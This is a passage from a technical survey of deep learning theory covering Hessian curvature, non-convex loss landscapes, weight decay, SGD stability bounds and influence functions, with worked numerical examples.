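A loss with a flat set of minima can still be convex, but Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that the loss of an over-parameterised network usually isn't. The minima of a convex function form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two minima is also a minimum. The solutions of $n$ nonlinear equations usually form a curved surface instead, like the curve $ab = 1$ in the two-weight network.

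Their proof uses the second sum in the Hessian. Suppose that at a perfect fit the outputs have a nonzero derivative and some $\nabla^2\phi_i$ has rank above $2n$. More than $n$ of its nonzero eigenvalues then share a sign. The error on example $i$ changes sign across the solution, so on one side these eigenvalues contribute more than $n$ directions of negative curvature. The first sum has rank at most $n$, so it cannot cancel them all. Liu and colleagues therefore replace convexity with a weaker condition, which only requires the gradient to stay large wherever the loss is large.

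When constraints outnumber weights, isolated minima with positive curvature in every direction become typical again, at least for models without continuous symmetries. Meterez and colleagues' language model had 168 million weights, counting its input and output layers, and was trained on 3 billion tokens. It can't fit every token exactly, so the rank argument doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues call such systems "almost" over-parameterised because they may look over-parameterised until the loss is quite low.

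### Cross-entropy may have no minimum

With cross-entropy, the training objective may have no minimum. For example, the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$ of a classifier with a single weight $w$ falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. This function is convex, but its curvature also falls towards zero, from 0.25 at $w = 0$ to 0.000045 at $w = 10$, so it is not $\gamma$-strongly convex over all $w$ for any $\gamma > 0$.

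The same happens whenever some setting of a linear classifier's weights gets every training example right, because scaling up the weights makes every prediction more confident. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the length of the weight vector must grow without bound for the loss to approach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the vector's direction does converge, to that of the classifier that keeps the training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks in 2020. According to *Position* (2026), they also saw the distance from the boundary, relative to the size of the weights, keep growing in image classifiers after the training error had reached zero.

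In the one-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps takes about 22,000 units of training time to reach $w = 10$, and the curvature at time $t$ is roughly $1/t$. The strong-convexity constant at the point where training stops therefore shrinks as training gets longer.

### Measured Hessians

In networks that don't fit their data perfectly, researchers have to measure the curvature to find out whether the objective is strongly convex near the solution. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol, 2019) estimates that the Hessian of a network with 3.3 million weights would fill about 20 terabytes. Researchers therefore compute only products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as two gradients, and apply the Lanczos method. This method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian and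 builds a small matrix from the results. The eigenvalues of that matrix approximate those of the Hessian, beginning with the most extreme.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) found a large cluster of eigenvalues around zero and a few far from it in very small networks. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) reported that adding weights only scaled the cluster, while changing the data affected only the outliers. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) notes that the number of outliers in these experiments often equalled the number of classes, but that the networks had only thousands of weights.

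Larger networks showed a similar cluster. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tracked the Hessian eigenvalues of image classifiers with between 460,000 and more than 10 million weights. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run. After that, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Large outliers appeared in networks without batch normalisation but were almost absent in networks with it.

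The size of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues relative to its positive ones at the end of training depended on the dataset. For an ImageNet classifier, the negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434 on the paper's scale, against 0.449 for the positive ones. On a second measure, which gives large eigenvalues more weight, the negative eigenvalues scored 0.025 and the positive ones 0.036. On CIFAR-10, the second measure gave 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.179 for the positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues think the results differ because a network can reach zero classification loss on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

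This fits the formula for the Hessian, in which the term that can produce negative eigenvalues shrinks as the errors shrink. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the training loss. A network that has stopped just short of a minimum can therefore appear to be at a saddle point.

Language models don't show the same clean split between outliers and a cluster at zero. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on their model, enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. After the largest few thousand, which belong mostly to the output layer, the eigenvalues fell off gradually as a power law. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, they shrank about ninefold for each tenfold increase in rank. A spectrum like this has no gap above zero that would give a useful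 $\gamma$.

Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues. In the Hessian rescaled by Adam's preconditioner, these were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. Almost all of them came from the input weight matrices of the feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, whose gradients are so small that Adam's rescaling greatly magnifies their curvature. The size of these eigenvalues is thus partly an effect of the optimiser, though the ordinary Hessian had negative eigenvalues too.

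Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and reported "extremely large negative eigenvalues". This is weak evidence about training, because they used only ten Lanczos steps and short passages from WikiText-2, a standard text collection. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model trained on WikiText-2, and there is no reason to expect a model to be at a minimum of the loss on data it didn't train on. Granziol and Juarev themselves call the plot only indicative.

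Many eigenvalues are too close to zero for their sign to mean anything, so *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its size exceeds a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue's. Using too little data also exaggerates negative curvature. When *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) cut the sample from 1 per cent of the training data to 0.1 and then 0.01 per cent, both the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative ones rose.

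Negative curvature seems to be very local. Alain and colleagues studied a small image network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They found that a quadratic described the loss fairly well over long distances along the direction of largest positive curvature, but only over a short distance along the direction of most negative curvature. At many other steps, the loss also curved upward along a direction that had negative curvature at step 2,500. The directions that break convexity keep changing during training, so one can't set aside a fixed group of weights and treat the loss as convex in the rest.

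### Paths that look convex

Even with negative curvature nearby, training might mostly move through convex terrain. Tran and colleagues tested this in the same image and language runs that they used for smoothness. For consecutive weights $w_{t-1}$ and $w_t$, they computed the convexity gap on the current batch:

$$f(w_t) - f(w_{t-1}) - \langle \nabla f(w_t),\, w_t - w_{t-1}\rangle.$$

If $f$ is convex, this quantity is never positive. On average it was negative for CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 and positive for ImageNet, and for BERT it kept changing sign.

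By Taylor's theorem, the gap equals minus half the average curvature along the step, multiplied by the squared length of the step. A negative gap therefore means only that the loss curves upward on average along the step, which is one direction out of millions. That direction is also the most likely to curve upward, since at the edge of stability the weights oscillate along the sharpest directions. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with small steps from $(1.1, 1.1)$ moves along the diagonal to $(1, 1)$. The gap is negative at every step, even though the loss curves downward in the perpendicular direction at every point before the end.

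The second test compares the whole run with its destination. Let $w^*$ be the final weights of an earlier run. The convexity ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_t \langle \nabla F(w_t),\, w_t - w^*\rangle}{\sum_t \big(F(w_t) - F(w^*)\big)}.$$

The ratio is at least 1 for a convex objective. The classical convergence proof for convex losses still works if the ratio is some positive $K$ below 1, but its bound grows by a factor of $1/K$.

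On CIFAR-10 the ratio stayed above 1 with AdamW and above 0.5 with SGD with momentum. For BERT it was between 0.1 and 1, which loosens the classical bound by at most a factor of ten. For GPT-2 it was negative with both optimisers, so the argument fails completely, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity. GPT-2's training objective thus looks convex from one step to the next but not over the whole run.

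Even the good results on CIFAR-10 don't show whether the objective is strongly convex, because the ratio is exactly 2 on any convex quadratic, however many flat directions it has. The ratio measures whether the negative gradient points towards one particular solution, while the stability proofs depend on the curvature along the line between two runs. Tran and colleagues also warn that a negative gap doesn't show that the landscape is convex, since good optimisers may find paths that look convex.

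### Can weight decay repair it?

The usual reply is that training minimises the loss plus a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$. This penalty raises every zero eigenvalue of the Hessian to $\mu$. It also gives cross-entropy a finite minimum because, as Alain and colleagues note, any amount of it makes the objective grow without limit as the weights do. In the one-weight classifier, $\mu = 0.0005$ puts the minimum at about $w = 5.8$, where the curvature is 0.0034.

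For the two-weight network, the penalty replaces the curve of minima with two points. Setting the gradient to zero gives $a = b = \pm\sqrt{1 - \mu}$ for $\mu$ below 1, and the Hessian at both points is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 - 2\mu \\ 1 - 2\mu & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $2 - 2\mu$ and, for small $\mu$, a smallest curvature of $2\mu$. Close enough to either minimum, the penalised objective is strongly convex.

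However, the region around the minimum where the objective is strongly convex is very small. On the diagonal $a = b = t$, the curvature in the perpendicular direction is $1 + \mu - t^2$, which turns negative once $t^2$ exceeds $1 + \mu$. For $\mu = 0.0005$, this happens 0.0007 from the minimum. Two runs would both have to stay inside that region for the strongly convex argument to apply.

Strengthening the penalty doesn't help the two-weight network, because a penalty strong enough to make the loss strongly convex around the origin also stops the network from learning, as the first section showed. In larger networks, the penalty has the same permutation symmetry as the loss. If the penalised objective were strongly convex everywhere, its only minimum would stay the same when any two units in a layer were swapped, so all the units in a layer would be identical, as in the averaging argument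 above.

Typical weight decay values are also small compared with measured negative curvature. Image classifiers commonly use values between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Ghorbani and colleagues' method blurs each eigenvalue by about 0.003, so a negative eigenvalue that stands out from zero in their ImageNet spectrum must be well above 0.003 in magnitude, at least several times the weight decay.

For language models the mismatch seems far greater. AdamW applies weight decay after rescaling the gradient, so a typical value of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian. With momentum 0.9 and a step size of 0.001, the large-batch threshold of $38/\eta$ from the previous section is 38,000. Meterez and colleagues found that large-batch training stays near this threshold and that the negative eigenvalues there were larger in magnitude than the positive ones, which suggests negative curvature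 on the order of 38,000. This estimate is rough, and their model trained without weight decay, but even if it were a thousand times too high, decay would not come close to cancelling the negative curvature.

Weight decay is most likely to make the objective strongly convex near the solution when a network has nearly memorised a small dataset, because the Hessian's negative eigenvalues shrink along with the loss. Even then, stronger decay can hurt generalisation. In *Truth or backpropaganda*, Goldstein, Geiping and colleagues found that weights with a small norm do not generalise best. They also proved that suboptimal local minima are widespread, so different runs may reach solutions that aren't copies of one another.

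The bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* requires a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, so the paper adds the size of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue, as an L2 penalty of that strength would. This is a legitimate way to get an upper bound, but the shifted Hessian belongs to a different objective from the one the model was trained on.

### What happens to classical statistics?

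Classical statistics also assumes a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Let $w_0$ minimise the expected loss, let $H$ be the Hessian of the expected loss there, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the training examples at $w_0$. Expanding the gradient around $w_0$ gives the trained weights as

$$\hat w \approx w_0 - H^{-1} g.$$

Because $g$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, its typical size in any direction is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for some constant $s$. In a direction with curvature $a$, the error in the weights is therefore about $s/(a\sqrt{n})$. Textbook confidence intervals and many formulas for the effect of changing a dataset start from this estimate.

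With $n = 50{,}000$ and $s = 1$, the error is 0.0045 if the curvature is 1, but 4.5 if the curvature is 0.001. The expansion also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic over a distance as large as the error. If the curvature is 0.001 and the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant 1, the guarantee from the previous section holds only up to a distance of $3a/\rho = 0.003$, which is 1,500 times smaller than 4.5. At zero curvature, the inverse doesn't exist.

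Many separate minima are less damaging than a continuous set of them. If the separate minima are all permuted copies of one another, they give the same predictions, and we can compare $\hat w$ with the nearest copy. With a continuous set, the trained weights have no fixed point to approach as the data grow, and training may stop anywhere along the set.

The classical formulas then give absurd answers. For a model that can represent the true distribution and is trained on the log loss, they put the expected generalisation gap at $m/n$, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. This ratio is 131 for Cohen and colleagues' network, whereas guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Sagun therefore concluded that theory assuming an invertible Hessian must be modified before it can apply to neural networks.

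In one modification, Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) study how the whole set of minima, rather than a single minimum, moves when the training inputs change slightly. In *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, they prove for fully connected ReLU networks, under a rank condition, that layer by layer and near a given solution, the set moves by at most a constant times the change in the data. This approach avoids inverting the Hessian, but it doesn't predict which point of the new set training will reach.

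Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count of weights with a measure of how much of weight space is nearly optimal. The volume of weights whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\kappa}$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, where $\kappa$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in $m$ directions and is constant in any others, $\kappa = m/2$. In the two-weight network, the nearly optimal weights form a strip around the curve $ab = 1$ whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\kappa = 1/2$ and the two weights count as one. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds only $1/4$ to $\kappa$.

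For predictions averaged over the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the data, the expected excess loss on new data is about $\kappa/n$ instead of the classical $m/(2n)$. This result holds without an invertible Hessian or a unique minimum, but it assumes a fixed model and a growing dataset. It also concerns an average over weights, whereas SGD returns a single setting, so applying it to a trained network requires a separate argument that SGD finds weights where the posterior is concentrated.

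## What is left of the stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent?

Because the losses of deep networks aren't convex, only the non-convex stability bound for SGD could still apply. It requires bounded gradients and smoothness, and under these assumptions each step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by up to $1 + \eta\beta$. How useful the bound is depends on how large $\beta$ is in practice and whether pairs of runs separate that fast.

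### The proof with measured curvature

At the edge of stability the sharpness is about $2/\eta$. The constant $\beta$ is at least this large, so the expansion factor is at least $1 + \eta \cdot 2/\eta = 3$. Over 20 steps this allows the distance between two runs to grow by a factor of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion.

The bound becomes vacuous much sooner than that. Take a step size of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200, with $L = 1$ and a loss between 0 and 1. When SGD first draws the example that differs between two neighbouring datasets, the two runs move apart by at most 0.02. Four steps later the proof allows a distance of 1.62, large enough to permit any difference in loss. Only the burn-in, the steps before that first draw, helps the bound, so after $T$ steps it is about $T/n$, which reaches 1 after a single pass over the data.

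Small-batch SGD settles at a lower sharpness than full-batch gradient descent, but this doesn't rescue the bound. The expansion factor depends on the curvature of the batch that both runs use, and some batches curve much more than the average. In the one-dimensional model of SGD from the section on curvature, let $k$ be the curvature of a random batch. At the noise threshold,

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[k^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[k].$$

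If no batch has negative curvature, $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$ is at most $k_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[k]$, so $k_{\max}$ is at least $2/\eta$. The expansion factor for the worst batch is then again at least 3, even if the average sharpness is low.

More generally, the sharpness of the training objective is only a lower bound on the per-example $\beta$, as in the linear-regression example with one long input. In the extreme case, a single example supplies all the curvature and $\beta$ is $n$ times the sharpness.

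Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated the constants for a convolutional network with 18,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The largest gradient norm during training was 78.7 and the largest Hessian norm was 1,692. If we use these as $L$ and $\beta$, with 60,000 training images and steps of $c/t$, the bound of Hardt and colleagues comes out as follows:

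| $c$ | Bound after one pass | Bound after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 9.7 |

Kuzborskij and Lampert used $c = 0.001$, which keeps the bound below 1, but the step sizes over the whole first pass then add up to only 0.012. The largest values seen on one run are only lower bounds on the true constants. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) report in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that bounding the stability constants analytically gives vacuous results even for small fully connected networks.

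### Only some directions push runs apart

The factor of 3 is a worst case that the measured sharpness doesn't produce. A direction of curvature $k$ multiplies the distance between two runs by $|1 - \eta k|$, so the sign of the curvature matters:

| Curvature $k$ | Factor per step | Factor over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $-2/\eta$ | 3 | 3.5 billion |
| $-0.1/\eta$ | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1.9/\eta$ | 0.9 | 0.12 |
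| $2/\eta$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2.1/\eta$ | 1.1 | 6.7 |

The curvature measured at the edge of stability is positive, and a curvature of exactly $2/\eta$ leaves the distance between the two runs unchanged. When the sharpness rises slightly above this threshold, the runs do separate along the top eigenvector, but the sharpness soon falls back. For a step to triple the distance, the curvature would have to be $-2/\eta$, as large in magnitude as the largest positive curvature.

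With small batches, positive curvature can also separate two runs. Suppose one example in a hundred has curvature 100, the rest have none, and the step size is 0.03. A step on the curved example doubles the distance between the runs and every other step leaves it unchanged, so the expected distance grows by 1 per cent a step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. But SGD is also unstable there, so the weights tend to leave.

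Sustained separation therefore requires lasting negative curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large negative eigenvalues in their image classifiers disappeared within 400 steps. Alain and colleagues found that the directions of negative curvature keep changing, so the same direction doesn't repeatedly multiply the distance. Language models are a harder case, because Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones after Adam's rescaling.

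In the two-weight network, two runs can separate exponentially for a while and then stop separating. The loss has curvature $-1$ along the diagonal at the origin. Suppose one run starts at $(10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$ and another at $(-10^{-6}, -10^{-6})$, both with step size 0.1. The distance between them grows by nearly 10 per cent a step for about 130 steps, more than 200,000-fold in total. The runs then settle at the minima $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the distance stays at 2.83. On the disc of radius 2, where $\beta$ is 7, the proof would allow growth by a factor of about $10^{30}$ over the same 130 steps. Near $(1, 1)$, a small displacement along the diagonal shrinks by a fifth at every step, so the effect of a disturbance depends on when it occurs as well as on its size.

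### Pairs of real training runs

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory by training pairs of networks on neighbouring datasets. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger image classifier AlexNet on ImageNet, and a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words. They removed one random training example, made a second dataset by replacing another example with it, and trained on both datasets with the same random seed. Every 100 updates they recorded the distance between the two networks' weights in each layer.

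The distance grew sub-linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. This is good evidence that the proof is pessimistic about most of training. It is weaker evidence about the start, because the distance could have tripled at each step and then slowed well within the first 100 updates, before the first measurement.

Other results agreed with the theory. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, as the convex bound suggests, even though the networks' losses aren't convex. When the researchers forced SGD to meet the substituted example at the start of training, the weights could drift apart much faster, most clearly on ImageNet. The burn-in argument relies on this effect. The theory fits less well on training time. The convex bound grows with every step, but Zhang and colleagues point out that generalisation doesn't usually get worse as training continues.

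In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead of the data. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment, perturbed the copy, and then trained both networks with identical randomness. Some perturbations imitated one extra step on an independently drawn batch, which is close to what happens when SGD first draws the differing example.

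Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. Kwok and colleagues detected this with the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two networks exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at its ends. If the loss were convex along that line, there would be no barrier. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier.

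The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially over training, but the curves for different perturbation sizes nearly coincided. If that holds across the tested range, from 0.01 to 10 per cent of the initial scale, the smallest perturbations must have grown by a factor about a thousand times larger than the largest did. A short burst of very fast growth followed by a plateau, as in the two-weight network, would explain both results.

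Kwok and colleagues call this early phase "chaotic", a word with a stricter meaning in physics. The usual test for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that tiny differences grow exponentially on average over unlimited time. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that sensitivity to the starting point should be defined without this exponent, because it doesn't determine how finite differences behave over a finite time. Their definition only requires that small changes might eventually lead to significantly different behaviour. One of their examples is a ball on the peak of a roof. Early training is sensitive in this sense, but a stability proof needs a rate of growth, which this qualitative definition doesn't supply.

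Sensitivity also fell with longer warm-up, larger batches and wider, shallower networks, and rose with Adam and weight decay. In the proof of Hardt and colleagues, however, weight decay at rate $\mu$ lowers the expansion factor to $1 + \eta(\beta - \mu)$, which should make training more stable. Kwok and colleagues suggest that weight decay may act by changing the sharpness, but they didn't test this.

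Pre-training usually made image classifiers less sensitive during further training on a new task, but more pre-training sometimes made language models more sensitive. In BERT, the distance between the weights had little or no relation to the barrier, so weight distance isn't a reliable measure of how different two networks are.

### Different weights, same test loss

All the ResNet models in these experiments reached 88 to 90 per cent test accuracy, whichever solution they ended in. The stability proof can't account for this because it relies on the distance between the weights, and networks with distant weights can compute the same function, for instance when they differ only in the order of their hidden units.

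Symmetries probably don't explain the whole result for ResNet-20. Kwok and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers didn't shrink. A better matching may exist, but the networks' internal representations also differed, and averaging the outputs of two networks gave better accuracy when their representations differed more. The runs seem to have learned different functions of about the same quality. Two classifiers with 89 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images make 1,100 mistakes each, so they could disagree on as many as 2,200 images.

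Such disagreements matter less for the generalisation gap than the proof implies. The expected gap is the average difference in loss on an example $z'$ between a network trained without it and one trained with it. These differences are signed, so they can cancel. If replacing an example randomly changes which images the network gets wrong, those changes are as likely to raise the loss on $z'$ as to lower it, and only the systematic benefit of having trained on $z'$ remains.

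The definition of uniform stability used by Hardt and colleagues also allows some cancellation, because it averages over the random seed before comparing losses. Suppose training ends in one of two distant solutions, with probability one half each, and replacing an example swaps the seeds that lead to each. Every pair of runs with the same seed then ends far apart, but the average loss on every example is unchanged, so the procedure is perfectly stable. The proof compares runs with the same seed, but the definition doesn't require this, so training can be too sensitive for the proof to work even when SGD is stable.

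### Random labels

Uniform stability also takes no account of the labels, and better constants would not fix this. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and its loss is 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct class. If every label is replaced with a random one, in the training set and in new data, any classifier has an expected loss of exactly 0.9 on new data. A network with enough weights, trained long enough to memorise its training set, has a training loss close to 0, so the gap between training loss and expected loss is close to 0.9.

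Uniform stability bounds the generalisation gap by the same constant $\varepsilon$ for every data distribution, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.9 or more for this training procedure. Even if the true gap on correctly labelled images is 0.05, uniform stability can't give a bound much below 0.9.

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, made this objection in 2017 in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which showed that standard image networks can memorise random labels. Stability bounds depend on the number of training steps, so they could distinguish true labels from random ones only if random labels took far longer to fit. In the 2017 experiments, random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

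Uniform stability also covers test examples that would never occur. On half-moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker located the point where replacing a training example could change the loss most. They report that this point usually lies far from any data.

### Losses on which SGD is unstable

Some non-convex losses really do make SGD unstable, so no cleverer proof could give a good bound from smoothness alone. In the downward-curving quadratic behind the exponential lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, the two differing inputs, $x$ and $x'$, differ along an eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$. With step size $\eta$, the expected distance between the runs satisfies

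$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,d_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\|x - x'\|.$$

Since $\lambda$ is negative, the distance grows exponentially. With 50,000 examples and $a = 0.01$, the formula $\exp(aT/2)/n^2$ gives a difference in loss of at least about $10^{99}$ after one pass.

A network's loss can't behave like this for long, because the quadratic decreases without bound and the usual training losses are never negative. Bounded gradients would also limit the separation, since two runs whose gradients have norm at most $L$ can't be more than $2\eta LT$ apart after $T$ steps. The lower bound therefore shows that smoothness is too weak an assumption, not that deep networks are unstable. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that analysing SGD for deep learning requires different conditions.

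Hardt and colleagues point out that full-batch gradient descent, which has no burn-in, isn't uniformly stable on non-convex losses either. If training starts on a ridge between two valleys, changing a single example can change which valley the run enters. When the valleys have different losses on new data, that one example also changes the trained model's loss on new data.

### Stability on the data at hand

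The main reply to both objections is to require stability only for data from the actual source. On-average stability bounds the expected difference in loss when $S$, the replacement example and the test example all come from that source. This expected difference is almost the same quantity as in the exact formula for the gap, so it can differ between real and random labels.

Kuzborskij and Lampert proved a bound of this kind for SGD with steps of $c/t$. It has the same form as the non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues, but replaces $\beta$ with a smaller constant $\psi$. Up to logarithmic factors, $\psi$ is the smaller of $\beta$ and

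$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^2 f(w_1; z)\| + \rho\left(c\sigma + \sqrt{c\,(R(w_1) - R^*)}\right).$$

Here $w_1$ is the starting point, $R$ is the expected loss on new data, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $\sigma$ measures the gradient noise. The first term is the average curvature at the start. The rest bounds how much the curvature can change during training. With small steps the weights stay near $w_1$, and a Lipschitz Hessian can't change much over a short distance. Starting in a flat region with a low loss therefore gives a better bound, which suggests choosing among several starting points before training.

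On the MNIST network, $\rho$ was about 3,824. If the initial loss is 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes, the square-root term adds at most about 183 to $\psi$, compared with a $\beta$ of 1,692. Kuzborskij and Lampert found that their bound was about ten times tighter than the uniform one, and tighter still when training started from partly trained weights.

However, this improvement has little value as a guarantee. The theorem requires $c$ to be at most $1/(4(2\beta\ln T)^2)$. With the measured $\beta$ and one pass over 60,000 images, this limit is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, whereas the experiment used 0.001. The theorem also covers at most one pass over the data.

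The bound doesn't separate real from random labels very well either. It depends on the trained model's expected loss on new data, which is part of what one wants to know, but that loss is raised to a small power. With $c = 0.001$ and $\psi = 183$, raising the loss from 0.05 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by only 1.6 if everything else stays the same. The generalisation gap could grow far more than that when random labels replace real ones.

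Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the numerical version on the half-moons dataset and found that it "consistently violates soundness", meaning that the supposed upper bound was below the true gap. One likely reason is that the constants were estimated. A maximum taken along one run can miss larger values elsewhere, which the theorem needs. They instead compute a guaranteed bound on everything that training could produce, an approach covered later with other computed certificates.

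For linear models, Zhang and colleagues proved an on-average stability bound that doesn't grow with training time and needs only a tiny penalty on the weights. Their proof uses the average curvature of the data instead of strong convexity of each example's loss. If that curvature is at least 0.2 in every direction that the data span, there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, and all other constants equal 1, the bound is 0.0016. But the theorem limits the step size to a constant times the penalty. At the smallest penalty allowed, of order $1/n^4$, the step size is of order $10^{-19}$, and the weights would barely move in any realistic training run.

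*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that stability analysis has had only limited success for deep networks, and that analyses of the optimiser seldom reveal which network structures are stable. It studies the smallest-weight network that fits the data exactly, rather than the distance between two sets of weights, and looks for conditions under which changing one example would leave that network nearly unchanged. Its results therefore apply to SGD only where SGD finds such a network.

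*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) tracks changes in predictions, so differences between weights that compute the same function no longer count. It considers replacing one training example and retraining from the same initial weights, and splits the resulting shift in a test prediction into two parts. One part comes from the replaced example's initial gradient, and the other from the change in how training on the whole dataset carries over to test predictions. Both can be computed for a particular pair of runs, but the values for one pair don't bound the effect of every other replacement.

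## Why do influence functions mispredict the effect of removing data?

Stability theorems bound the largest effect that any single training example could have. An influence function instead estimates the effect of one particular example, without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for models with few parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, using it to trace a model's mistakes to the training examples responsible and to find mislabelled data. The derivation assumes a unique minimum, an invertible Hessian and a nearly quadratic loss, so comparing the estimates with real retraining shows how much it matters when those assumptions fail.

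### From a zero gradient to a formula

Let $\hat w$ be weights that minimise the training objective $F$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $F$ there. Removing example $z$ leaves the objective, up to a constant factor,

$$F(w) - \frac{1}{n} f(w; z).$$

Let $w_-$ be the weights that minimise this new objective. Its gradient is zero at $w_-$, so

$$\nabla F(w_-) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla f(w_-; z).$$

Now approximate both sides near $\hat w$. On the left, the gradient of $F$ is zero at $\hat w$, so at $w_-$ it is about $H(w_- - \hat w)$. On the right, the gradient of the removed example is about the same at $w_-$ as at $\hat w$. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the influence formula:

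$$w_- - \hat w \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat w; z).$$

The inner product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a test example $z'$ gives the predicted change in that loss.

The simplest case is the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$, whose minimiser $\hat w$ over $n$ data points is their average. The Hessian is 1, and the influence-function formula predicts that removing $z$ moves the average by $(\hat w - z)/n$. The exact change is $(\hat w - z)/(n-1)$. The two differ slightly because the formula doesn't subtract the removed example's curvature from the Hessian.

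Each step of the derivation uses an assumption. The gradient of $F$ is zero at $\hat w$ only if training reached a minimum. Expanding around $\hat w$ makes sense only if retraining ends close to the old minimum. Strong convexity ensures this by allowing only one minimum. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ requires every eigenvalue of $H$ to be nonzero. Treating the gradient of $F$ as linear introduces the error derived earlier, which is at most $\frac{1}{2}\rho d^2$ at distance $d$ from $\hat w$.

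Small curvature makes both of the last two steps less reliable. With 50,000 examples and a gradient of length 1, removing an example moves the weights by 0.00002 along a direction of curvature 1, but by 0.02 along a direction of curvature 0.001. If $\rho = 1$, the guarantee for the quadratic approximation holds only up to a distance of 0.003, which the second move far exceeds.

Influence functions can still be accurate when the objective has a flat direction, if the examples' gradients have no component along it. Suppose the two-weight network trains on 100 examples with input 1, half with target 1 and half with target 2. Every point on the curve $ab = 1.5$ minimises the objective, so $H$ has no inverse. But every example's gradient is a multiple of $(b, a)$, which is perpendicular to the curve. We can therefore use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the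 rest. It predicts that removing an example with target 2 lowers $ab$ by 0.005, and retraining lowers it by 0.00505. Retraining may end anywhere on the new curve, so we can predict the network's output but not its weights.

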